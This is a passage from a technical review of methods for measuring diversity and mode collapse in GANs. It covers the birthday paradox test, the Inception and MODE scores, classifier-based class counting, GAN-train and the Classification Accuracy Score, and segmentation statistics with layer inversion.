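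The people who proposed the test do not always make this distinction in their summaries. In the lecture slides *How can machines learn without supervision?*, Arora (2018) says that a distribution with frequent near-duplicates in samples of size $s$ has "only $s^2$ distinct images". *Do GANs learn the distribution?* (Arora, Risteski and Zhang), the 2018 version of the work, still presents the test as a way to estimate support size.

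### Faces

For their main experiment, Arora and Zhang used CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. They measured the similarity of two images by the distance between their pixel values. Theis and colleagues had shown that shifting an image by two pixels can make this measure unreliable, but it worked well here, probably because CelebA's faces are centred and aligned.

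They tested three GANs. DCGAN is a standard convolutional design. MIX+DCGAN trains three generators and three discriminators together and picks one of the generators for each new image. ALI trains an encoder alongside the generator. For DCGAN and MIX+DCGAN, about half of all samples of 400 contained a duplicate. ALI needed samples of 1,000 to reach the same rate, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 720,000, about six times the value for the other two.

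By comparison, a generator that had memorized all 200,000 training photographs and picked from them at random would produce duplicates in half of all samples of about 530. DCGAN therefore produced duplicates more often than such a generator would, and ALI less often. When Arora and Zhang searched for the training photographs closest to the duplicates, they found different faces, so DCGAN had not just memorized part of the training set.

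Arora and colleagues, who introduced MIX+DCGAN, had compared grids of its faces with grids of DCGAN's by eye and judged its faces more diverse. The duplicate test showed no difference between the two methods. Either the improvement was too small for the test to detect, or the grids were misleading.

The figures for faces are not settled. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, a survey by Padala and Gujar (2018), reports different numbers from the 2018 version of the work: samples of 800 for DCGAN and MIX+DCGAN, and of 1,200 for ALI. Because $\beta$ grows with the square of the sample size, these numbers would quadruple DCGAN's $\beta$ to about 460,000 and reduce ALI's advantage from a factor of six to about two. The order of the GANs would be the same, but DCGAN would no longer do worse than a memorized training set.

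### Objects and bedrooms

Pixel distance failed on CIFAR-10, where animals and vehicles appear in all kinds of positions. Arora and Zhang instead trained a classifier on the ten labelled classes and measured distances between its top-layer features. With DCGAN, the most similar pairs were mostly blurry blobs, so they switched to Stacked GAN, which had the best Inception Score on this dataset at the time. Stacked GAN also takes the desired class as an input, which let them test each class separately.

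| Class | Sample size at which more than half of samples contain duplicates | Equivalent number of equally likely images |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, bird, deer, ship | 500 | 180,000 |
| Dog | 300 | 65,000 |
| Horse | 200 | 29,000 |
| Cat, truck | 100 | 7,100 |
| Automobile, frog | 50 | 1,800 |

CIFAR-10 has 6,000 photographs of each class, so a random sample of about 91 from one class, drawn with replacement, would contain a duplicate half the time. By this standard, the generator's aeroplanes were far more varied than a memorized class, its cats and trucks were roughly as varied, and its automobiles and frogs were less varied. Counting the images in each class would not have revealed this, because the user chooses which class the generator produces. The generator had the best Inception Score of its time, so a high score does not rule out heavy repetition either.

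The generator made one particular automobile very often, and something similar happened with frogs and cats. In this situation $\beta$ can be far below the support size, so the figure of 1,800 does not mean that the generator could draw only 1,800 automobiles.

The result was more extreme when Arora and Zhang trained DCGAN on about three million bedroom photographs from LSUN, a large collection of scenes. Because all the photographs belonged to one category, Arora and Zhang could not train a classifier to supply features, so they went back to pixel distance. The five most similar pairs were all corrupted images with the same noise pattern. They counted 43 corrupted images in a sample of 900, or almost 5%. When they excluded these, even the most similar pairs did not look alike.

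If the judge counts the noise pattern as a repeated image, it alone limits $\beta$ to about 440, and half of all samples of 35 would contain a duplicate. Otherwise, the test finds no duplicates from the bedroom generator. Arora and Zhang call these results inconclusive. The lack of other duplicates is also weak evidence of variety, because pixel distance may not have ranked similar bedrooms near the top.

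The test is also hard to apply to blurry images. Arora and Zhang wanted to compare GANs with variational autoencoders, which the theorem does not cover because their training does not use a discriminator. But the faces from a variational autoencoder had blurred eyes, hair and mouths, so Arora and Zhang could not tell whether two faces were the same. The test therefore works best on generators that make sharp images, and it cannot show whether GANs lose variety in exchange for sharpness.

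### Diversity and discriminator size

The theorem suggests that larger discriminators should force generators to produce more variety. Arora and Zhang checked this by training DCGANs on faces with eight discriminators of different widths. The widest had eight times as many channels per layer as the narrowest, and so about 64 times as many parameters. They measured diversity as the square of the sample size at which half of the samples contained a duplicate. This measure grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters and then levelled off, perhaps because further gains would have required more layers too.

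This agrees with the theorem, but it is not strong evidence that the theorem explains the repetition, because a generator may benefit from a better discriminator in many ways. Mądry, Aiylam and colleagues call the finding unsurprising in their lecture notes, *Are GANs Truly Distributive Learners?* (2018), and Arora and Zhang describe the experiment as a crude first test. The Stacked MNIST results of Metz and colleagues fit this pattern, but those of Lin and colleagues do not, so the relation seems to depend on the rest of the set-up.

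### What the person adds and costs

For faces, the test needs no labels, list of modes, pretrained network or reference sample, although Arora and Zhang used the training photographs to check for memorization. It relies instead on a person's ability to recognize faces. This also makes the test easy to understand, because a doubtful reader can look at a pair of generated faces and see that they match.

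People may disagree on what counts as a match, and Arora and Zhang give no rule for deciding. Mądry and colleagues consider this a more serious problem than uneven probabilities. CelebA, for example, contains photographs of about 11,000 people, so a random sample of 400 includes at least seven pairs of the same person on average. A judge who counted any two pictures of one person as duplicates would find them in almost every sample, and the real data would appear to have collapsed, while a judge who insisted on the same pose and lighting would hardly ever find any. A test on real photographs would have shown how strict Arora and Zhang's judgements were, but they did not report one.

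The choice of similarity measure also matters, because the person sees only the 20 pairs it selects. A poor measure can leave out duplicates, which makes the generator look more varied than it is. Arora and Zhang therefore treat their figures as upper limits, since a better measure could only reveal more duplicates. The measure matters more as generators improve. If a generator could produce a billion equally likely images, a sample would need about 37,000 images to have a 50% chance of containing a duplicate. The measure would then have to place that duplicate among the top 20 of nearly 700 million pairs.

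On CIFAR-10, the solution to this problem relied on labels. The features came from a classifier trained on human-labelled images, and the generator used class labels. The test did not need labels for the generated images, but it worked only because people had already labelled thousands of similar photographs. It gave no clear answer for the bedrooms, where no such classifier was available.

The test also requires many human judgments. At 20 pairs per sample and 20 samples per GAN, a person would have to judge 3,200 pairs to compare eight discriminators at a single sample size, and would have to try several sizes to find the one at which half of the samples contain duplicates. An automatic similarity threshold could replace the person, but someone would still have to choose the threshold.

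Even if people identify duplicates perfectly, the test can only detect images that a generator makes too often, not those it leaves out. If the training data are half cats and half dogs, a generator that made a billion different cats and no dogs would almost never produce a duplicate in a sample of 1,000, so it would pass the test more easily than one that made 10,000 different cats and 10,000 different dogs.

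## Classifiers trained on labelled data

The birthday paradox test cannot detect that a generator produces no dogs, but you can find this out by counting the images that a classifier labels as cats and as dogs. The classifier has to learn from photographs that people have labelled, but it can then sort thousands of generated images in minutes without anyone looking at them.

### The Inception Score

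The first widely used score of this kind was the Inception Score, which Tim Salimans and colleagues introduced in 2016. To compute it, one passes generated images through Inception, as for FID, but keeps the predicted categories instead of discarding them. For each image $x$, the network outputs a probability $p(y|x)$ for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes $y$. The average of these probabilities over all the generated images, $p_g(y)$, gives the overall share of each class. The score is

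$$\text{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p_g(y)\big)\Big)$$

Its logarithm is the difference between two entropies, which measure how evenly probability is spread over the classes:

$$\ln \text{IS} = H(y) - H(y|x)$$

$H(y)$ is high when the generated images cover many classes evenly. $H(y|x)$, averaged over the images, is low when the classifier assigns each image to one class with high probability.

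*A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) proves that the score always lies between 1 and 1,000. It reaches 1,000 when the classifier assigns every image to a single class with probability 1 and all the classes are equally common. *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (2018) points out that a generator that stored one clear image per class would meet both conditions. Such a generator would reach the maximum score with only 1,000 distinct images.

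A generator that always produces the same image gets the lowest possible Inception Score. The average of identical predictions is that same prediction, so $p_g(y)$ equals $p(y|x)$, the divergence is zero and the score is $e^0 = 1$. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) states this correctly, but several other works do not. *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* (Che, Li and colleagues, 2016) states that a model that collapses to one very bad image can have a "perfect inception score" because $H(y|x)$ can be high and $H(y)$ low, which is the opposite of what a high score requires. Later papers repeated the claim. *Ten Years of Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2023) warns that extremely similar samples inflate the score, which is true only if the generator still covers many classes.

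The Inception Score can therefore detect missing classes, but not a lack of variety within a class. Even then, a low score does not by itself show that classes are missing, because uncertain classifications also lower it. A generator that omits 100 of 1,000 classes and makes perfectly clear images of the other 900, equally often, scores 900. A generator that makes all 1,000 classes equally often scores about the same if the network gives each image a probability of about 98% for the right class and 2% for one other.

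A high Inception Score does not require recognizable images. Barratt and Sharma started from random pixels and repeatedly made small changes to each image until Inception assigned it a high probability of belonging to a chosen class. They did this for every class in turn and reached a score of 986 with images that look like noise. They also advise against using the score for anything other than ImageNet generators. When they applied Inception to CIFAR-10, which contains only ten kinds of animals and vehicles, "milk can" was among the ten most common predictions.

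### The MODE score

The Inception Score takes no account of how common each class is in the training data. Che and colleagues tried to correct this with the MODE score, which adds the known class shares $p_{\text{train}}(y)$:

$$\text{MODE} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p_{\text{train}}(y)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p_g(y)\,\|\,p_{\text{train}}(y)\big)\Big)$$

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2017), in *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D(x)) Alternative*, showed that the MODE score equals the Inception Score because the class shares of the training data cancel out. The second divergence was meant to penalize a generator whose class shares differ from those in the training data. In the first divergence, the training shares appear only in the term $-\mathbb{E}_x \sum_y p(y|x) \log p_{\text{train}}(y)$. This equals $-\sum_y p_g(y) \log p_{\text{train}}(y)$,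 because the average of $p(y|x)$ over the generated images is $p_g(y)$. The second divergence contains the same term, so subtracting it from the first leaves $H(y) - H(y|x)$.

If 90% of the training images are cats and 10% are dogs, and the classifier is perfect, a generator that reproduces these proportions gets a MODE score of 1.38, while one that wrongly makes equal numbers of cats and dogs gets a better score of 2. This flaw had little effect on Che and colleagues' own experiments because they used the score on MNIST, where the ten digits are almost equally common.

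Zhou and colleagues proposed replacing the Inception Score with the AM score, which accounts for the class shares in the training data. Borji gives it as $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{train}}(y)\,\|\,p_g(y)) + H(y|x)$, where lower is better. The generator that keeps the 90:10 ratio now scores 0 and the other scores 0.37. Borji also describes a modified Inception Score that compares the predictions for different images of the same class, to reward variety within the class. However, a confident network gives nearly the same prediction for any two photographs of golden retrievers, even very different ones.

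### Counting classes in a balanced dataset

A single number cannot identify which classes are missing. Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry (2018), in *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions*, instead compared the shares of the classes directly. Their first test has four steps:

1. Choose a labelled dataset with the same number of images in each class.
2. Train a GAN on it without giving the GAN the labels.
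3. Train a classifier, the annotator, on the same images with their labels.
4. Generate a large number of images, label them with the annotator and count each class.

Because the classes are equally common in the training data, a generator that has learned the distribution should produce them equally often. With 10,000 generated images and two classes, the standard error of a 50% share is only half a percentage point, so chance has little effect on the share.

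Three datasets came from CelebA, whose photographs carry 40 yes-or-no labels for attributes such as smiling. Each dataset combined two attributes into four classes, for example smiling or not smiling, with or without makeup. Two more datasets came from LSUN, one with three types of room (bedroom, kitchen and classroom) and one with five (bedroom, kitchen, conference room, dining room and living room).

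They tested DCGAN, ALI, WGAN, BEGAN and Improved GAN. WGAN trains its discriminator to estimate a distance between the real and generated distributions. BEGAN's discriminator is trained to reconstruct images. Improved GAN, from the paper that introduced the Inception Score, was also trained on class labels, which gave it an advantage over the others. BEGAN failed to train on LSUN, so only the other four were compared on that dataset.

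None of the GANs reproduced the balance. ALI came closest overall, but the ranking of the others depended on the dataset. DCGAN was fairly balanced on CelebA and badly unbalanced on LSUN, while WGAN showed the opposite pattern. A GAN's result on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its result on another.

On LSUN, the class shares were fairly even with three types of room, but with five, some types almost disappeared. Santurkar and colleagues conclude that finer classes make mode collapse easier to see. This is plausible, but the GANs in the five-class test were new ones trained on different photographs, and the extra rooms may have been harder to learn. To separate the two explanations, one could count the same generator's images with a coarse annotator and then with a finer one.

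They also repeated the count at different points in training and found that the imbalance did not shrink. With WGAN and Improved GAN, the most common class changed repeatedly, much as the generator in Goodfellow's toy example moves from cluster to cluster. With BEGAN, the same classes dominated throughout. A single count at the end of training can therefore show that a generator is unbalanced, but which class it lacks may depend on when training stopped.

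### When the annotator is wrong

The annotator for smiling was right on 92.4% of real test photographs. Suppose for simplicity that an annotator is right 92% of the time on both of two classes. If a generator makes only unsmiling faces, the annotator will label 8% of them as smiling, and a class that is entirely missing will appear to have a share of 8%. In general, if the true share of smiling faces is $p$, the annotator reports

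$$q = 0.92\,p + 0.08\,(1-p) = 0.08 + 0.84\,p$$

A true share of 10% becomes 16.4%, while a true share of 50% stays at 50%. Such errors make a generator look more balanced than it is.

With four classes, mistakes about either attribute can hide the fact that a class is missing. The makeup annotator was right 90.9% of the time. Suppose a generator never makes smiling faces with makeup and makes the other three classes equally often. If the two annotators make independent mistakes, equally often in each direction, they will still label about 5% of the faces as the missing class, which should have a 25% share.

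Unequal error rates can also make a balanced generator look unbalanced. If an annotator that labels every image as either a bedroom or a living room recognizes 98% of bedrooms but only 88% of living rooms, a generator that makes equal numbers of each will appear to make 55% bedrooms. Santurkar and colleagues found that different GANs often favoured the same classes. Some classes may be harder for every GAN, but the same annotator labelled all the GANs' images, and its errors could have the same effect.

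If we know how often the annotator confuses each pair of classes, we can correct the count. Let $C_{ij}$ be the probability that it assigns class $i$ to an image of class $j$, as measured on labelled real images. This table of probabilities is the confusion matrix. The reported shares $q$ and the true shares $p$ then satisfy

$$q = C\,p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = C^{-1} q$$

With two classes and 92% accuracy, this reduces to $p = (q - 0.08)/0.84$, which corrects the reported 8% to zero. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) studied this method in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, for problems such as estimating how common a disease is in a new population. They proved that it converges to the right answer even with a biased or inaccurate classifier, if two conditions hold.

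The first condition is that the matrix has an inverse. It has none if the annotator cannot distinguish two classes at all, and if the annotator can barely distinguish them, the correction greatly magnifies errors. At 55% accuracy, the divisor is 0.10 instead of 0.84, so an error of one percentage point in the reported share becomes an error of ten points in the corrected share. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a variant that uses the classifier's probabilities instead of only its top prediction, but this variant also requires a matrix with an inverse.

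The second condition, which is harder for a GAN to meet, is that the generated images within each class have the same distribution as the real photographs in that class, so that only the class shares differ. A generator with within-mode collapse violates this condition, so the annotator's error rates on real photographs may be wrong for generated images.

Santurkar and colleagues found that an annotator's accuracy can differ considerably between real and generated images. For another experiment, they trained a separate GAN on each class, so they knew each generated image's intended class. The smiling annotator agreed with the intended class for 98.2% of WGAN's faces, compared with 92.4% accuracy on real photographs. If such a generator made only unsmiling faces and the annotator labelled 1.8% of them as smiling, the corrected share of smiling faces would be −7%, which is obviously wrong.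 On bedrooms and kitchens, accuracy was 98.2% for real photographs and 87.8% for WGAN's images. If such a generator made only bedrooms and the annotator labelled 12.2% of them as kitchens, the corrected share of kitchens would be 11%, which is plausible enough that the error could go unnoticed.

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) applies a related correction to generated images, to measure whether a generator produces groups of people in fair proportions. It also gives a range for each corrected share. But a correction of this kind can be no more accurate than the error rates it uses, and measuring those rates on generated images requires labelling a sample of them by hand.

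### Boundary distortion

Even a perfect class count would not detect a generator whose smiling faces all have the same broad grin. Santurkar and colleagues designed their second test to detect such losses of variety, particularly boundary distortion, their term for a loss of variety at the edges of a distribution. For example, a generator might make broad smiles and neutral faces but few slight smiles. They illustrate the problem with a GAN trained on a single 75-dimensional Gaussian. The real points spread equally far in every direction, but the generated points spread much less in some directions than in others.

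To test for mode collapse, researchers train one GAN on smiling faces and another of the same type on unsmiling faces. They draw equal numbers of images from the two, label each image by the GAN that made it, and train a classifier on the labelled images. They test this classifier on real photographs and compare it with an identical classifier trained on real photographs. If the generated images lack slight smiles, the classifier does not learn where to draw the line between the classes, and it makes more mistakes on real faces.

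They used two classifiers: a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of the pixel values, and a 32-layer deep network called a ResNet. For comparison, they also trained both on random subsets of the real photographs. The table shows percentage accuracy on the smiling task.

| Training images | Linear model, on its training images | Linear model, on real test photographs | ResNet, on real test photographs |
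|---|---|---|---|
| All 156,160 real photographs | 85.7 | 85.6 | 92.4 |
| 1/64 of them (2,440) | 87.6 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| 1/256 (610) | 91.5 | 82.4 | 82.1 |
| 1/512 (305) | 93.7 | 80.0 | 77.8 |
| 1/1,024 (about 150) | 95.0 | 76.2 | 71.2 |
| WGAN | 96.8 | 83.4 | 65.3 |
| ALI | 94.5 | 80.1 | 55.8 |
| DCGAN | 100.0 | 77.1 | 63.3 |
| Improved GAN | 100.0 | 70.2 | 61.6 |
| BEGAN | 98.5 | 69.5 | 64.1 |

For training the linear model, WGAN's images were as useful as 610 to 2,440 real photographs, ALI's as useful as about 300, and DCGAN's as useful as 150 to 300. Images from Improved GAN and BEGAN were less useful than 150 real photographs. BEGAN came last, although its faces looked good.

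Santurkar and colleagues also tried ten times as many generated images. Accuracy rose from 80.1% to 82.4% for ALI and changed by no more than 0.1 points for the others. The shortfall therefore comes mostly from the generators' distributions, not from too few samples.

WGAN did best on the second test, although the class count showed that it was clearly unbalanced on CelebA. The two results are compatible because the second test fixes the class proportions by drawing the same number of images from each GAN. It therefore cannot detect a missing or under-represented class, only problems within the classes. The Inception Score did not help find these problems. Santurkar and colleagues recomputed it with the smiling annotator in place of Inception, which makes 2 the highest possible score. Improved GAN scored highest, at 1.88, while real photographs scored 1.69.

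They attribute the low accuracies to a lack of variety, because the annotator recognized the generated smiles at least as reliably as real ones. But the low accuracies could also arise because the smiling and unsmiling faces came from two separately trained networks. Each network may leave faint traces of its own in every image, and a classifier could learn to tell the networks apart by these traces while learning little about smiles. It would then do very well on generated images and badly on real ones.

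A linear model trained on WGAN's images to distinguish men from women reached 84.0% accuracy on real photographs. A ResNet trained on the same images reached 50.0%, no better than guessing. The images must have contained useful information about the difference, so a lack of variety alone does not easily explain the ResNet's result. As a control, one could train two GANs on random halves of the same class and check whether a classifier can tell their images apart.

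### GAN-train and the Classification Accuracy Score

One method is to train a classifier on generated images and test it on real ones. Researchers had invented it independently at least four times by 2019. Later versions usually test conditional GANs, which take the desired class as an input. Because one network generates the images for every class, the classifier can no longer rely on differences between separately trained generators.

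Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, call the resulting accuracy GAN-train and pair it with GAN-test, the accuracy of a classifier trained on real images and tested on generated ones. GAN-test measures whether the generated images are recognizable members of their class. It does not measure variety, since a generator that had memorized a single training image would score very well.

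"How good is my GAN?" tested whether the two scores measure different things by damaging CIFAR-10 photographs in known ways. It added the same noise to the full training set and to a random 5,000 of its 50,000 photographs. GAN-test was 95% in both cases, while GAN-train fell from 91% to 80%. FID rose only from 27.1 to 29.6. It also replaced up to 20% of the pixels in each photograph with black or white dots. GAN-test fell from 82% to 15%, but GAN-train barely changed. GAN-train therefore falls when variety is lost, but at least one kind of poor image quality has little effect on it.

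The scores also differed between GANs with the same FID. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, an SNGAN and a version of WGAN both had an FID of 15.6. SNGAN's GAN-train was 45.0% and WGAN's was 26.7%, compared with 69.4% for real photographs. WGAN's GAN-test was also lower, at 40.4% against SNGAN's 59.4%, so image quality probably explains part of the difference.

Shmelkov and colleagues also varied the number of generated images. On CIFAR-10, SNGAN's GAN-train accuracy stopped rising after about 15,000 to 20,000 images, and DCGAN's after about 5,000. SNGAN reached 82.2%, the accuracy a classifier would reach if trained on between 5,000 and 10,000 real photographs. If all the generated images were perfect, this number of photographs would be a rough estimate of how many distinct images the generator can make. When the images are imperfect, it only measures how useful they are as training data.

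Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, applied the test to ImageNet. They replaced every training photograph with a generated image of the same class, trained a ResNet and measured its accuracy on real photographs. The ResNet reached 42.65% when trained on images from BigGAN-deep, then one of the best GANs, compared with 73.09% when trained on real photographs. With images from VQ-VAE-2, a generator that is not a GAN, it reached 54.83%, even though VQ-VAE-2 had a much worse FID (38.05, compared with 11.78 for BigGAN-deep).

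They then deliberately reduced the variety of BigGAN-deep's images. Generators of this type often use truncation, which replaces any random input too far from zero. A low threshold gives cleaner but less varied images.

| Training images | Inception Score | FID | Accuracy on real photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep, threshold 0.2 | 339 | 20.75 | 5.11 |
| BigGAN-deep, threshold 1.0 | 215 | 7.42 | 39.07 |
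| BigGAN-deep, threshold 1.5 | 109 | 11.78 | 42.65 |
| BigGAN-deep, threshold 2.0 | 50 | 28.67 | 40.98 |
| Real photographs | 332 | 2.47 | 73.09 |

At the lowest threshold, the generated images had a higher Inception Score than real photographs, but a classifier trained on them was almost useless. The weakness shown by the one-image-per-class generator therefore also occurs in a real network. FID was best at a threshold of 1.0, while classifier accuracy was highest at 1.5.

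The test also gives an accuracy for each class, which shows where a generator fails. For four ImageNet classes (balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula), a ResNet trained on BigGAN-deep's images classified none of the real photographs correctly. Counting classes would not reveal this failure because, as with Stacked GAN, the user chooses them. The accuracy alone does not show whether the generated balloons lack variety or do not look like balloons, so someone has to inspect the images.

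Ravuri and Vinyals list several ways a poor generator can score well. One that memorized the training set would match real photographs exactly. One that made perfect images half the time and pure noise otherwise could also score well, because the noise need not affect how the classifier treats real photographs. The test also costs more than FID because it requires training a new ImageNet classifier for each generator, which in 2019 took about ten hours and cost $15.

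The score has stayed useful for longer than the Inception Score. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) reports 69.24% for images from Imagen, a text-to-image diffusion model adapted to ImageNet. A diffusion model turns noise into an image in many small steps. For some classes, Imagen's images were better training data than real photographs. Imagen's original training on images from outside ImageNet may partly explain the result, so the score does not cleanly measure how much of ImageNet the model reproduces.

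### Where the human work goes

The test needs labelled data, but running it takes little human work. The classifier was trained to recognise smiles using labels on more than a hundred thousand photographs, and labels were also needed to select equal numbers of images from each class. Once trained, it can label a million images as easily as a thousand, and nobody has to judge pairs of faces, as they do in the birthday paradox test. Santurkar and colleagues write that their methods need only "minimal human supervision". They acknowledge the dependence on labelled datasets and reply that several large ones already exist. The test is therefore easy to apply to faces and rooms, but of little use for a collection that nobody has labelled.

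The balanced dataset also limits which GANs the test can examine. Like the planted benchmarks, the test requires training a new GAN and assuming that the result applies to others of the same type. But the class count doesn't require a balanced dataset. If an existing GAN's training set has labels, one can compare its class shares with those in the generated images. Boundary distortion is harder to measure on an existing GAN that does not take a class as input, because the test needs a separate generator for each class. An annotator could label the generated images instead, but its mistakes would enter the training data.

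People also choose which classes to count. Santurkar and colleagues picked common attributes that a classifier could recognize accurately. This keeps classification errors low, but it favours large and distinct modes, which a GAN is probably least likely to miss. A generator could make smiling and unsmiling faces in equal numbers but never make anyone over 40, and counting smiles would not reveal the omission. Using all of CelebA's labels at once would not solve the problem, because its 40 yes-or-no attributes have about a trillion combinations, far more than the number of photographs in the dataset.

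Santurkar and colleagues argue that their second test is less narrow. The GANs are trained without information about which classifier will use their images, so a good result suggests that they have reproduced the whole boundary between the classes. But the table shows that the linear model needs little variety. It reached 85.0% accuracy with 2,440 real photographs and 85.6% with 64 times as many, so images from two generators that had each memorized 1,220 photographs would score within a percentage point of the larger set. The gap would be wider with the ResNet, at 87.8% compared with 92.4%. Even then, the test covers only variety that helps to recognize a smile, so accuracy might hardly change if all the backgrounds were the same.

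## Segmentation and inversion: finding the objects a generator leaves out

A classifier that labels whole images gives a picture of a church the same label whether or not anyone is standing in front of it. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for objects missing from generated scenes. They compared how much of each object appears in real and generated images, then tried to make the generator reproduce real photographs of the objects it seemed to leave out.

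### Measuring the area of each object

A segmentation network assigns every pixel of an image to a type of object, such as bed, curtain or person. The first method uses one in four steps:

1. Take 10,000 real images from the GAN's training set and generate 10,000 more.
2. Segment all of them with a network that distinguishes 336 classes of object.
3. Count the pixels of each class in each image.
4. Compare the average area of each class in the real and generated images.

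Bau and colleagues call the results generated image segmentation statistics. They plot the averages as a bar chart of the most common classes, and summarize all 336 in a single number, the Fréchet Segmentation Distance or FSD:

$$\text{FSD} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the vector of mean pixel counts, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the counts, and $g$ and $t$ denote generated and training images. This is the FID formula with object areas in place of Inception features, so each entry of $\mu$ is the mean area of a kind of object that a person can name.

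"Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate" applies the test to three GANs trained on bedroom images from the LSUN dataset. WGAN-GP adds a penalty to WGAN that stabilizes training. Progressive GAN starts with tiny images and adds layers to both networks as the images grow. StyleGAN, its successor, feeds a transformed version of the random numbers into every layer.

| Images compared with real bedrooms | FSD | Some of the objects with too little area |
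|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 | Beds, curtains, cushions |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 | People, cushions, carpets, lamps |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 | Doors, wardrobes, people |
| A second sample of real bedrooms | 5.57 | – |

The last row is a control that compares two random samples of real photographs. Such samples never match exactly, so even a perfect generator would score about 5.57 at this sample size. StyleGAN's score is four times that, and WGAN-GP's is 77 times. The birthday paradox test was inconclusive for bedrooms, but this method ranks three generators and lists what each one lacks.

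On LSUN's outdoor photographs of churches, where the control scored 2.57, Progressive GAN generated too few people, cars and fences. Bau and colleagues also list palm trees and signboards, and report that the generator fills the space with too much earth, river and rock. Rarity does not explain these gaps, because the generator underproduces people more than fountains even though people are more common in the training photographs. Other Progressive GANs generated too few chairs in kitchens and coffee tables in living rooms.

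The statistics indicate only that people and fences cover fewer pixels in the generated scenes than they should. In this report's terms, they are under-represented modes, but not necessarily missing ones. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) claims more than the statistics support when it describes these objects as "systematically absent".

The average area also combines how often an object appears with how large it is, so a generator that drew people half as often but twice as large would get the same bar as the real data. The covariance term in the FSD would change, but large objects dominate the FSD. Suppose a clock appears in 2% of bedrooms and covers 1% of the image when it does. If we ignore correlations between classes and measure area in percent, a generator that never draws a clock adds $0.02 \times 1^2 = 0.02$ to the FSD. One that makes beds cover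 31% of the image on average instead of 30% adds $1^2 = 1$, which is 50 times as much. A low FSD therefore does not rule out missing objects, and the clock might also be too rare to appear in the bar chart.

### Reconstructing real photographs

Area statistics can show that a generator produces too few people, but not what it produces in their place. To find out, one can take a photograph of a person and search for the most similar image the generator can make. This is called inversion because it goes from an image back to the random numbers $z$. Researchers commonly do the reverse, printing the training photograph closest to each generated image.

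Metz and colleagues used inversion in 2016 to compare GANs trained on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of unrolling. For each of 1,280 training photographs, they searched from three random starting points for the $z$ that gave the smallest pixel error. The average squared error was 0.0231 for the plain GAN and 0.0181 with ten steps of unrolling. Of the four versions they compared, the plain GAN gave the best reconstruction for only 0.63% of the photographs. Many of its reconstructions were fuzzy, and the researchers concluded that the originals probably came from dropped modes. But three starting points may not be enough to find the best $z$, and unrolling may have made the generators easier to search as well as more varied.

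Wu and colleagues had stronger evidence that their search was not at fault when GANs failed to reproduce certain handwritten digits. The same search reproduced almost all of those digits with variational autoencoders, whose generating networks had the same layout as the GANs'. They also checked the search's accuracy on images the models had made, but warn that good accuracy on those images does not guarantee good accuracy on real data.

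Creswell and Bharath (2018), in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, inverted photographs they had kept out of training. When they inverted a photograph of red lace-up shoes using a DCGAN trained on about 50,000 pictures of shoes, the reconstruction had no laces. They also tried handwritten characters from alphabets that were not in the training data, so a failure on those is not evidence of mode collapse.

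### Layer inversion

These searches worked on small generators, but Progressive GAN has 15 layers. When Bau and colleagues searched directly for $z$, they could not recover even images that the generator itself had made. Without this check, they might have blamed the generator for failures caused by the search.

Their solution, layer inversion, splits the generator into a few early layers $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and a block $G_f$ that contains all the later ones:

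$$G(z) = G_f(r), \qquad r = g_n(\cdots g_1(z))$$

The early layers turn $z$ into an intermediate list of numbers $r$, and the later layers turn $r$ into an image. Instead of looking for the best $z$, one looks for the best $r$:

1. Train an encoder to estimate $z$ from an image. Bau and colleagues trained it one layer at a time, using only images and intermediate values that the generator had produced.
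2. Give the encoder a real photograph, and pass its estimate of $z$ through the early layers to get a first guess at $r$.
3. Make small changes $\delta_i$ to the outputs of the early layers until the later layers produce an image as close as possible to the photograph.
4. Compare the two images and note which objects have disappeared.

Step 3 minimizes

$$\ell\big(x, G_f(r)\big) + \lambda \sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2$$

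where $x$ is the photograph. The first term measures the difference between the images, both in their pixels and in the features of another pretrained network. The second term penalizes large changes, so that $r$ stays close to values that the early layers could produce.

In the reconstructions, plausible scenery replaced large human figures, vehicles, signs and monuments. MIT News' *Visualizing an AI model's blind spots* shows a church photograph whose reconstruction omits a pair of newlyweds. Some architectural styles also disappeared even though the building kept its overall shape, a loss that counting 336 object classes could not have revealed. Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator skips difficult objects altogether rather than drawing them badly.

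### What a failed reconstruction proves

"Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate" argues that a generator cannot produce any image that its later layers cannot produce. The early layers turn each $z$ into an $r$, and the later layers turn that $r$ into an image. The generator's possible images are therefore a subset of those that the later layers could make if we were free to choose any $r$. For example, the generator cannot produce a person by a fence if there is no $r$ from which the later layers can make one.

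The logic is sound if the search finds the best $r$, but layer inversion uses a penalty that keeps $r$ close to the encoder's guess. The later layers might therefore be able to make the photograph from an $r$ that the search never reaches.

A failed search can still be evidence against the whole generator if the search reliably succeeds on images the generator does make. Bau and colleagues tested this on 100 generated images, for which they knew the correct $z$ and $r$. The full method recovered both the intermediate values and the pixels, with an average correlation above 99% with the true values. If a photograph were a typical output of the generator, the search would probably have found it.

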